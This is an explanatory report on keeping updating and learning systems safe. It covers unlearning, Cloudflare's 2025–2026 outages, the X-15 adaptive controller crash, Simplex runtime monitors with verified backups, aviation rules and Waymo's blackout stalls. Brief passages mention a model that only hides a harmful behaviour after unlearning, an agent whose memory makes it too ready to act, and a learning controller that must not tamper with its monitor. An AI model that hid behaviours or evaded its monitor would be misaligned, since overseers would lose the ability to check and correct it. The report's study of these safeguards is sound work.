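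Machine unlearning is meant to avoid that cost. Developers train or edit the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, while keeping its other abilities. Goemans and colleagues list it among the safeguards developers can apply to a model. Using it for repair requires reliably removing a harmful pattern from the weights, which Barez still considered an unsolved problem in January 2026. Success is also hard to confirm, because a model that seems to have unlearned something dangerous may only have stopped showing it, as in the spurious forgetting described earlier.

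Unlearning would have no obvious target in the self-trained models of Shao and colleagues, because their training data contained no openly harmful examples to remove. The models would have to be trained again to behave safely. Memory can cause the same difficulty. When a hundred individually harmless records of finished tasks have together made an agent too ready to act, deleting any one of them changes little, and staff have to restore an older snapshot of the memory or clear it.

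## Cloudflare in November 2025: an automatic update that stopped a network

Restoring an earlier version is quick once people know which update caused the trouble. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare's engineers needed more than two hours to find that out. The company's machines sit between websites and their visitors, storing copies of pages and filtering out attacks. Roughly 20% of websites use them, according to a company estimate cited by Krebs on Security (2025). For about three hours, many of those sites showed visitors error pages. The fault was in the automatic process that kept a machine-learning model up to date, not in anything the model had learned.

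### A file rebuilt every five minutes

One Cloudflare product estimates whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program (a bot). A model scores the request from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). The product's documentation, *Bot scores*, classifies scores from 2 to 29 as likely automated. Website owners write their own rules, such as blocking every request that scores below 30.

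The model bases its score on features, which are traits of a request, such as the technical details a browser sends with it. A feature file lists them. In November 2025 a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare's software sent each new copy to the whole network. That makes 288 files a day, far too many for a person to approve. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) that the file has to go out often and fast because attackers keep changing their tactics. The model itself probably changed much less often, since according to the documentation earlier models came out months or years apart.

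### From duplicate rows to error pages

At 11:05 UTC that day, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database as part of an effort to keep one user's bad query from affecting others. The query behind the feature file retrieved the columns of a table without specifying which database to use. This had been harmless while the query had access to only one description of the table. After the change, it also had access to the underlying copies, so the same features appeared more than once.

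The proxy, the program that handles each request, sets aside memory in advance for at most 200 features. Only about 60 were in use, so the limit looked high enough. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features. The number must have more than tripled to pass 200, and Prince doesn't explain the difference.

The proxy detected that the file was too big and produced an error, but the code that received the error was written as if loading the file could never fail. It used the command "unwrap", which takes the result if there is one and crashes the program if there isn't. Requests that depended on the bot module then got an error page. Cloudflare had trusted the file because it came from its own database, and afterwards promised to check such files as strictly as anything a customer submits.

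### Three hours to replace one file

Prince dates the first failures to 11:20 in the text of the post and 11:28 in its table. The monitoring company ThousandEyes, observing from outside Cloudflare's network, saw errors rise sharply at around 11:30.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changed the database permissions. |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | The first failures occurred. |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detected the problem, and engineers began investigating a minute later. |
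| 13:05 | Engineers moved two affected services to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage. |
| 13:37 | They were confident that the feature file was the trigger. |
| 14:24 | They stopped the system from making and sending new files, and finished testing an old one. |
| 14:30 | The old file was in place everywhere, and most traffic flowed again. |
| 17:06 | All services were back to normal. |

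Cloudflare took 129 of the 182 minutes after 11:28 to identify the file, 47 more to stop the bad copies and test a good one, and six to deploy it. Diagnosis therefore made up most of the repair time in the availability formula. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from December, puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, roughly an hour less than the total from Prince's times.

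Diagnosis was slow partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was rolling out the database change gradually, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, so good and bad files alternated unpredictably. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) describes how the same test of the same service might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. If half the database had the change, then whatever remedy the engineers tried, the next file had an even chance of being good and making the remedy appear to work. Once the whole database had the change, every file was bad and the network stopped recovering.

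Internal faults rarely come and go like this, so the engineers suspected an attack, possibly from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that had recently been flooding targets with traffic. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page then failed too. The page ran entirely on other companies' machines, so some staff suspected that someone was attacking both it and Cloudflare's network. The first visible symptom was also misleading. It appeared in Workers KV, a storage service that relies on the proxy, and engineers spent time limiting traffic to that service when the fault was elsewhere.

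### A fault that blocked its own repair

The crashes also slowed requests that still worked. Cloudflare's debugging software automatically collected extra details about each crash, and there were so many crashes that this used a large share of the machines' processing power.

Customers had to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings. The login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Most customers who weren't already logged in could not log in from 11:30 to 13:10. From 14:40 to 15:30, after the good file had arrived, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard, and many attempts failed again.

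Cloudflare's own staff had similar trouble. According to the December plan, security systems kept some of them from the tools they needed, and some internal systems had failed along with the network. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), a blog post on reliability, quotes Cloudflare's account of an earlier outage, in July 2019, when some engineers lost access because a security feature disabled the accounts of people who rarely used the control panel. They had to use an emergency route that few of them had practised. People get little practice with emergency tools because severe outages are rare.

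Some customers took their sites off Cloudflare and sent visitors straight to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first of these moves at about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem. X switched at around 13:40 and became reachable again, but connections from Tokyo took 112 milliseconds instead of 1.2 because the nearest server was much farther away. Other customers couldn't switch because they needed Cloudflare to do it. Krebs on Security reports that some couldn't reach the Cloudflare dashboard, and others also relied on Cloudflare for DNS, the system that directs visitors to their sites.

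### Fail closed, fail open or keep the old file

When a check breaks, a system can either stop everything it can't check (fail closed) or let everything through (fail open). The outage showed how hard it is to predict which will happen.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one. The bad file crashed the new version's bot module, and that version failed closed, returning error pages. The old version failed open and kept running, but it gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's documentation defines zero as "not computed", but customers' rules that blocked every score below 30 also blocked zeros, and so blocked human visitors. Customers on the old version whose rules didn't use the bot score noticed nothing.

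Failing open is usually better for a news site, since a few hours of unwanted bots do less damage than a few hours without readers, but it is usually worse for a login service. Cloudflare Access, which controls who may enter companies' internal applications, failed closed during the outage. People couldn't log in, but no one got into an application without a successful login.

Sites that left Cloudflare also failed open. Aaron Turner of the research firm IANS told Krebs on Security that several high-profile sites had gone without its protection for about eight hours. Attackers could see from public records that a site had left and try attacks that Cloudflare would normally have stopped. One company Turner advised saw a huge increase in logged activity and was still working out how much of it was malicious.

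In this case, a better choice than failing open or closed was for a machine to reject the bad file and keep using the last valid one, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". Detection gets out of date this way, but a list of features that worked at 11:00 would have been nearly as good at 14:00. Because nothing visible breaks, the system could go for weeks without adapting unless the rejected file also triggers an alarm. A machine that has just started may have no earlier file, so engineers still have to choose whether it should fail open or closed then.

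### What safer updates cost

The easiest remedy is to check the file before sending it. Counting the features and looking for duplicates takes a fraction of a second and would have caught the fault. But such a check finds only the errors someone thought of, so a file with 60 wrong features would pass.

Staged release protects against faults nobody foresaw. Engineers install a change on a small share of machines, watch how they perform, and then extend it in steps. Cloudflare already released software this way, first to its own employees and then to free customers. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives the example of a health check that requires fewer than 0.1% of requests over ten minutes to end in a server error. If the new version fails the check, the system rolls it back before anyone knows what went wrong.

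If the first stage handles 1% of traffic and every request there fails for ten minutes, that does only as much damage as six seconds of total failure across the network.

Releasing each file in stages would delay it. Four stages of ten minutes each would take 40 minutes, and the database would produce eight newer files in that time. Releases can overlap, so a new one could still start every five minutes, but each file would be 40 minutes old when it reached the last machines. An attacker with a new method would have that much longer to use it. Cloudflare's accounts of the outage contain no estimate of how much the delay would weaken detection.

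A health check that counted only server errors would have caught the crashes in the new proxy but missed the false blocks in the old one, because blocking a visitor doesn't produce a server error. To catch the false blocks, engineers would also have to watch the scores, for example the share of requests that score zero.

Automatic rollback saves the time people need to notice a problem and agree on what to do, but it brings false alarms and interruptions. In a pipeline Cloudflare uses for other settings, every failure stops the release and holds up all other changes until a person finds the cause. Cloudflare describes this approach as safer but tiresome. The company replays data from past incidents to test whether its health checks react quickly enough. Brahmbhatt and colleagues cut the time for a batch of these tests from about 30 hours to two.

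Cloudflare had known of the conflict between speed and safety since at least 2019. In July of that year, one faulty firewall rule caused an outage. Willison (2019) explains that such rules skipped most of the usual release stages so that the company could respond quickly to newly discovered weaknesses. According to Cloudflare, the failure began at 13:42 UTC and traffic fell by as much as 82%. Engineers ended it with a kill switch, a control that turns off one feature without replacing the software. Packt Hub reports that turning off the whole set of firewall rules restored traffic at 14:09. This was a deliberate choice to fail open, and it left customers without those protections until 14:52.

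### A kill switch that caused an outage

After the November outage, Prince promised more kill switches. On December 5, less than three weeks after the outage, a kill switch brought down part of the network. To protect customers from a serious weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually releasing a change that let the firewall inspect larger requests. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so they turned it off.

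The gradual release caused no trouble. The kill switch went through the system that changes settings across the whole network within seconds, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) explains that nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before. The software correctly skipped the rule, then crashed while looking for its results. The outage lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC, and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. This time only the old proxy failed, because the new one didn't have the bug.

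The repair was much faster than in November, probably because a person had just made the change and could reverse it. Cloudflare believed the protections it had promised in November would have helped, but it hadn't finished installing them. It halted all other changes to the network in the meantime.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because operators need as many ways as possible to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. That seems right, and the 2019 outage would have lasted longer without one. But a kill switch has to work fast, which leaves little time to roll it out in stages. It is also rarely used, so parts of it may never have run before. Engineers can reduce this risk by trying each switch on a few machines before they need it.

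### "Code Orange: Fail Small"

On December 19, Cloudflare announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme that took priority over all other work. It aimed to release changes to settings as carefully as Cloudflare releases software, make each part of the network able to handle failures in other parts, and give staff and customers access to their tools in an emergency. Cloudflare planned to finish by the end of March 2026.

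The programme itself caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which staff had removed by hand on request. Engineers automated the removals to make them safer. The new software queried the database for blocks awaiting deletion but left a value in the query empty, so the database returned every block on the list and the software started deleting them all. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that it withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 25%, before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes.

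The program worked through the list gradually, so it was stopped before it had deleted all the settings. Engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not what the program might do on its own. Stopping it didn't bring the deleted settings back, and restoring them took until 23:03 UTC. Tuber and Trumic give a total of six hours and seven minutes, but the times they list, 17:56 to 23:03, are an hour shorter. Cloudflare was still building a system to restore saved copies of these settings. It also planned a circuit breaker, which would automatically stop changes that spread too fast or too widely. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system intended to improve reliability had contributed to the failure.

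Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on May 1 that the work was complete. A new tool, Snapstone, bundles a settings change into a package, releases it in stages and rolls it back automatically if health checks fail. It can handle both a data file like November's and a switch like December's. If a machine can't read a new feature file, it now keeps the old one, or lets traffic through if there is no old one. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" settings changes no longer reach the whole network at once, so some still do.

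Cloudflare can still release some updates quickly under staged release. Workers, the service that runs customers' programs, now has separate copies for different groups of customers. Free customers get new versions first and most often, so they bear more of the risk, while the most critical groups get them more slowly. In one week in April, Cloudflare started more than 50 such releases, many of them overlapping.

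Cloudflare built backup ways to access 18 important internal services in an emergency. On April 7, more than 200 staff practised using them. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a few tools. Wider access speeds up repairs but also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

Cloudflare also wrote its lessons down as rules for programmers, including one against using "unwrap" in live software. AI reviewers check all code against the rules and send doubtful changes to a person. These checks should stop the November and December bugs from recurring. They mainly improve robustness, because experts write the rules for faults they already understand.

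Cloudflare expects that a repeat of the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible, but a trial with a deliberately faulty file would be better evidence, and the announcement mentions none. On November 26, 2026, the dashboard and the tools for changing settings partly failed again, and customers again had trouble reaching their controls. *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026), on outages.live, relays a notice that stored pages and security features kept working, whereas a year earlier they had failed along with the dashboard. One partial outage with a different cause is weak evidence that the parts are now more independent.

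In late August 2026, Cloudflare still described periodic training for its bot model. Its documentation now describes an engine called Adaptive Intelligence, which retrains more frequently to keep up with new attacks. Scores can shift as it learns, so Cloudflare advises customers to check periodically that their rules still work. Suppose a retrained model gives some human visitors a score of 25 where the old one gave 35. A shop that blocks everything below 30 would turn them away, and no machine would crash or report a server error.

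## Flight control: a simple verified controller behind a learning one

On November 15, 1967, the US Air Force pilot Michael Adams had 17 seconds before his X-15 rocket plane broke up, far less than the six minutes Cloudflare's engineers needed to install a tested file across their network. In that time, the plane's adaptive flight control system, which changed its own settings in flight, swung the tail surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The breakup killed Adams. As of 2014, it was the only fatal accident on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

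### What the X-15's controller adjusted

An average X-15 flight lasted about 12 minutes after a bomber released the plane, and the highest went above 350,000 feet. In dense air, a small movement of the tail turned the plane sharply. At the top of its climb, the tail had almost no air to push against, so small rockets steered instead. Two of the three X-15s flew with settings that only the pilot could change. The third had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own settings.

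NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. When the pilot moved the stick, the system calculated how fast the aircraft should rotate and compared this with its actual rotation:

tail movement = gain × (desired rotation rate − actual rotation rate)

The gain sets how strongly the tail reacts to an error. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the pilot's commands closely, but if the gain is too high, the aircraft overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and begins to oscillate.

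The MH-96 kept the gain close to that point by raising it until the controls began to tremble slightly and lowering it when the trembling exceeded a set size. It didn't need to measure speed or air density, because the trembling indicated how much gain was safe. Only three gains adapted, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, but they changed throughout the flight without anyone's approval.

The system flew 65 times, and NASA considered it better than fixed settings for flights out of the atmosphere. It damped the plane's wobbles early in the descent, before the air became thick. It also coped with changes to the aircraft, such as half an inch of experimental coating on one side of the tail.

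However, adaptation hid things from the pilots. Lowering the landing gear normally tips an aircraft slightly, so the pilot can tell that the gear has moved. The MH-96 cancelled the tipping, and pilots missed having that cue. They also rarely noticed when an electronic part failed, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. This made the aircraft more robust but gave the pilots less warning of trouble.

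### Why it did not save the aircraft

A minute after launch, an experiment on the wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what followed. Adams reported two warning lights and then the loss of the automatic damping in pitch and roll. Ground control acknowledged the problems but kept telling him that he looked "real good". He was also relying on an instrument with two display modes and probably mistook one for the other. The plane drifted sideways and went into a spin at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*.

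After three turns the plane came out of the spin, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began the oscillation that destroyed the plane.

The weakness had appeared on two earlier flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA found that the pilots had commanded faster movement than the tail could deliver. These large commands also overloaded the electronics, which masked the small trembling that the system used as a warning. Without that warning, the MH-96 raised the gain further, past the point of instability. The missing signal counted as a sign that all was well, as it did when Cursor discarded broken tool calls.

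Two features of the aircraft made this worse. Slack in the control linkages delayed the trembling, so the gain could stay at its maximum as the plane fell back into dense air. The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so when pitch control used all of their available movement, none was left for roll. This happened again on Adams's last flight, just after the spin.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined whether a better adaptive controller would have saved the pilot. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of control on one side of the tail. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, dived and spun, much as the real one had. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design, which starts from a conventional controller prepared in advance for different flight conditions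 and adds an adaptive part that adjusts several numbers. When the tail reaches its limit, the controller calculates how much of the error is due to that limit and adapts only to the rest. With this design, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre.

The simulation is not enough to support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that a modern controller would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe. It tested a steady loss of control, which is simpler than an intermittent electrical fault. No controller would have corrected Adams's instruments or made ground control abort the flight, and Barshi and colleagues think an abort would very likely have saved him.

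They also found that the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control. He was supposed to do so, but this fallback depended on his remembering it while overloaded, and the evidence suggests that he forgot.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published a design that makes the switch automatically. Crenshaw (2008) describes this design, called Simplex, as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. A powerful controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the vehicle, and a simple controller that engineers have verified serves as its backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller while it can still rescue the vehicle. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

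*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs for sorting a list. One is fast but too complicated to verify, and the other is slow but proved correct. A small checker lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. It then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The answer is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

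The monitor often can't check whether a vehicle's steering command is the right one, but it can check whether the backup controller could recover after the command. If the backup couldn't, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the Boeing 747's, a design with more than 25 years of use. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

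The backup has to be simple as well as different. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo points out that splitting a budget between several designs can make a system less reliable. The MH-96 had duplicate electronics, which protected it if a part failed, but both copies adjusted the gain in the same flawed way.

### Describing the states that are still safe

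The recoverable set contains every state from which engineers have proved that the backup will keep the vehicle safe. A state is a list of numbers, such as position, speed and angle. There are infinitely many states, so nobody can test them one by one.

Engineers often describe the set with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, V, that never rises while the backup is in control. Suppose V is at least 2 in every dangerous state. If the backup takes over when V is below 2, the vehicle can't reach any of those states, because V would have to rise.

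Imagine a drone that can move only left or right and must stay within 1 metre of a fixed point. Let x be its distance from the point in metres and v its speed in metres per second. The backup pulls it towards the point like a spring and resists its motion like a shock absorber of strength b:

acceleration = −4x − bv

V = ½v² + 2x²

While the backup is in control, V changes at a rate of −bv², so it never increases. At the 1-metre limit, V is at least 2, so every state inside the limit with V below 2 is recoverable. Half a metre from the point, 2x² equals 0.5, so ½v² must be below 1.5. The backup can therefore take over safely there at any speed below √3, or about 1.7 metres per second.

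This test is cautious because it does not include the energy that the shock absorber removes on the way. The drone might therefore recover from some faster speeds than the test allows. A tighter proof would let the powerful controller use more of the available space.

### When a vehicle has to brake

The monitor can switch only when it makes a check, so it has to allow for the worst the controller could do before the next one. Suppose a vehicle is moving towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The backup brakes at 5 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the controller may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². With v for the speed, T for the time between checks, a for the acceleration and b for the braking, the distance needed is

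vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

In 0.1 seconds the vehicle travels 2.0 metres and reaches 20.3 metres per second. It then needs 20.3²/10, or 41.2 metres, to stop, so the monitor has to hand over to the backup about 43.2 metres before the obstacle. If the monitor could check continuously, 40 metres would be enough.

| Time between checks | Distance before braking | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
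| 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 41.2 m | 43.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.4 m | 46.2 m | 56.6 m |
| 1 s | 21.5 m | 52.9 m | 74.4 m |

Slower checks add distance because the vehicle goes further before it brakes and may also be going faster by then. By the same formula, a human supervisor who takes two seconds to react would have to start reacting 113.6 metres before the obstacle.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the powerful controller makes its decisions. The 43.2 metres would still be correct if that controller were a neural network that learned during every trip. By contrast, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) uses a Lyapunov function to design the adaptive controller itself, so an engineer who changes how the controller adapts has to prove it stable again.

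A monitor and a verified backup avoid much of the retesting at issue in the dispute over continual learning. New versions of the learning controller need no trials to show that the vehicle won't hit the obstacle, but they still need tests for everything else, such as whether the vehicle reaches its destination.

The proof holds only if the learning controller cannot accelerate faster than 3 m/s², delay the backup or tamper with the monitor. Sha requires engineers to verify this kind of protection and timing, along with the backup itself. The monitor can also help them spot an update that makes the learning controller worse, because the backup will probably have to take over more often.

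### The F-16 and the X-62A

Sha counts people among the components that nobody can verify. In one of his examples, a patient can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a similar safeguard against the pilot. It locates the aircraft by GPS and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

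The system starts the recovery at the last instant, according to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. This resembles the braking example, in which the monitor waits as long as the backup can still succeed. Waiting also spares fighter pilots, who often fly low on purpose, from early interruptions they would resent. Pilots can override the system, as Defence Blog notes.

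AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, September 2016) reported what was then considered the fourth confirmed save. The pilot had lost consciousness in a training manoeuvre that May, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. Fighter Sweep reports that the system began to pull up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. In a vertical dive at that speed, the aircraft would have hit the ground in about eight seconds.

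These saves are strong evidence for an automatic backup, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance without one. AFRL also states that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of them, which would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths. This estimate comes from the system's developer, so it deserves less weight than the recorded saves. The F-16 evidence also doesn't show how well a backup works with a learning machine, which a software update can change overnight in a way that pilots don't change.

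The X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments, comes closer. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026) describes a simulated attack, despite its title. After a missile warning at high speed, an AI agent turned the aircraft sharply, accelerated, descended and broke the missile's lock. Two pilots sat in the cockpit with their hands off the stick.

The flight shows that an AI agent can carry out a violent manoeuvre in a real aircraft. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can learn in flight, because the Air Force had been training this one for years beforehand. Two people on board are also a weaker safeguard than a verified backup. They can judge situations that no engineer foresaw, but they need time to notice a fault and take over, and a sudden manoeuvre leaves them very little. On the X-15, Adams had to diagnose several faults at once and apparently forgot the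 switch he needed.

### Where the guarantee stops

A proof about braking is reliable only if the numbers in it are accurate. If the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², but the monitor still hands over at 43.2 metres after the controller has been accelerating, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h. If the road is dry but the sensor places the obstacle 5 metres too far away, it could hit at about 25 km/h. Engineers can allow for such errors by making the backup brake earlier, but it then interrupts more journeys that would have been safe.

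The components that the monitor relies on also can't be left free to learn. If the monitor uses a neural network to find obstacles in camera images, retraining that network can invalidate the guarantee even though the backup hasn't changed. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions affect the description of the world that other components depend on. They want the vision system to report how uncertain it is, and to answer "unknown" instead of guessing when conditions go beyond what it was designed for. The monitor could then brake early, but only if the network detects that it is operating outside those conditions.

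Engineers also have to choose a backup action that is safe in the circumstances. Braking to a halt avoids the obstacle, but a stopped car can also cause harm, as happened in the San Francisco blackout described in the next section. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so its backup has to keep it flying.

No one knows how to write down a recoverable set for a chatbot. Speed and distance describe a braking vehicle well enough to calculate where it will stop, but no short list of numbers describes a conversation or predicts what a user will do with an answer. Refusing to answer is the closest equivalent to braking, but it can harm a user who needs urgent help.

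An AI agent that uses tools is easier to guard in some respects. A bank could have a small verified program reject any payment above £100. Like Sha's sorting program, the agent could then learn freely, and the limit would still hold. But the verified program would not detect a £50 payment to a fraudster. A monitor can prevent a kind of harm only if someone has defined it precisely, and nobody has done so for many of the harms that worry people about language models.

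### What aviation rules allow

European regulators don't currently plan to let safety-related AI learn in flight, with or without a backup. On November 10, 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed rules, listed in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act.

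In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers must train a model outside operation and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. Operators then monitor the model in service for signs that it is getting worse. Some medical regulators also approve a plan for future changes in advance, which a later section describes. EASA plans to publish a second proposal that connects the general requirements to existing aviation rules.

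The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers and warned against giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said that EASA expected no approvals before 2035 for AI that cooperates with people or makes decisions they can override, and none before 2050 for AI whose decisions people cannot override.

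EASA is nevertheless studying more ambitious systems. In 2026 it released draft guidance on AI that covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation for the first time. The consultation on the draft closed on August 12. EASA (2026) writes that the human user of advanced automation might be remote or absent. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a controller before certification without violating the ban, as long as the controller stops learning before it enters service.

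The industry's own standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, sets out how to develop and check aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, now due on December 31, 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

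Simplex could eventually give regulators a reason to relax the ban. Aviation already allows less trusted software to command more trusted software. In an example from Sha, a flight guidance system certified to a middling safety level commands an autopilot certified to the highest. A learning controller might be acceptable in the same position, with a verified monitor and backup below it. But EASA also expects operators to keep records that investigators can trace. If a controller was still learning when the aircraft crashed, investigators would need a copy of the controller as it was at that moment, even if the backup had been verified.

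## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests for human help

A driverless car that doesn't know what to do usually stops. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis in the city stopped during the same few hours, and some got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, but the people who respond to the cars' requests for help couldn't keep up.

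When a traffic light is out, a Waymo car treats the intersection as a four-way stop. Sometimes it first sends a remote helper a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Helpers give advice but don't steer, and the car can reject the advice. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, published with a reply from the trucking company Aurora (2026), Waymo explains that helpers aren't assigned to watch particular cars. Each request goes to a free helper with the right training, who usually answers within seconds and then takes a request from another car.

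### Two accounts of the evening

Waymo (2026) gave its account of the blackout on January 30 in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's records |
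|---|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | Signals began to go dark. Cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. | |
| 2:20 PM | | A Waymo blocked traffic at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it. |
| About 3 PM | Waymo began recalling cars because its own buildings had lost power. | Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline. |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed. | |
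| 5:28 PM | | Staff reported that a disabled Waymo had stopped an ambulance sent out at 5:14. |
| 5:43 PM | | Dispatchers reported that a Waymo was blocking Grant Avenue, where a fire crew needed to pass. |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspended its service. | Staff called again to ask when someone would move the car in the ambulance's way. |
| 6–8 PM | Waymo was parking cars or calling them back to its depots. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars peaked. |

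The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A dispatcher who had called about Grant Avenue was still on hold ten minutes later, at 5:53. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that day, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, someone had to retrieve the car.

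In total, 829 cars stopped, an average of about 1.9 times each. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistook stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo also points out that some cars were waiting in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle rather than at dark signals, and the filing doesn't separate these cases.

Waymo's 96% figure can mislead in the other direction, because it includes any car that blocked a lane for half an hour and then drove away. The regulator had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing doesn't include the durations.

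SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson gave a similar figure in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), saying that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. The city thinks its numbers are too low because its staff were handling an emergency and had little time to record what the cars were doing.

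### A queue for human attention

The delays after 5 PM follow from the arithmetic of queues. In the following example, all the numbers are invented except the fleet size.

Suppose 40 helpers each need 30 seconds per request. One helper clears 120 requests an hour, so all 40 clear 4,800. Each of the 829 cars drives for six minutes (0.1 hours), asks a question, waits for the answer, and drives on. If the average response takes R hours, a car makes one request every 0.1 + R hours. Together the cars can't receive more answers than the helpers can give:

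829 / (0.1 + R) ≤ 4,800

R ≥ 829/4,800 − 0.1 ≈ 0.073 hours, or about 4.4 minutes

The average response therefore takes at least 4.4 minutes instead of 30 seconds. At any moment, about 480 cars are driving and 349 are stopped. This is the best case, because it assumes every helper is busy all the time. If requests come in bursts, the wait is longer.

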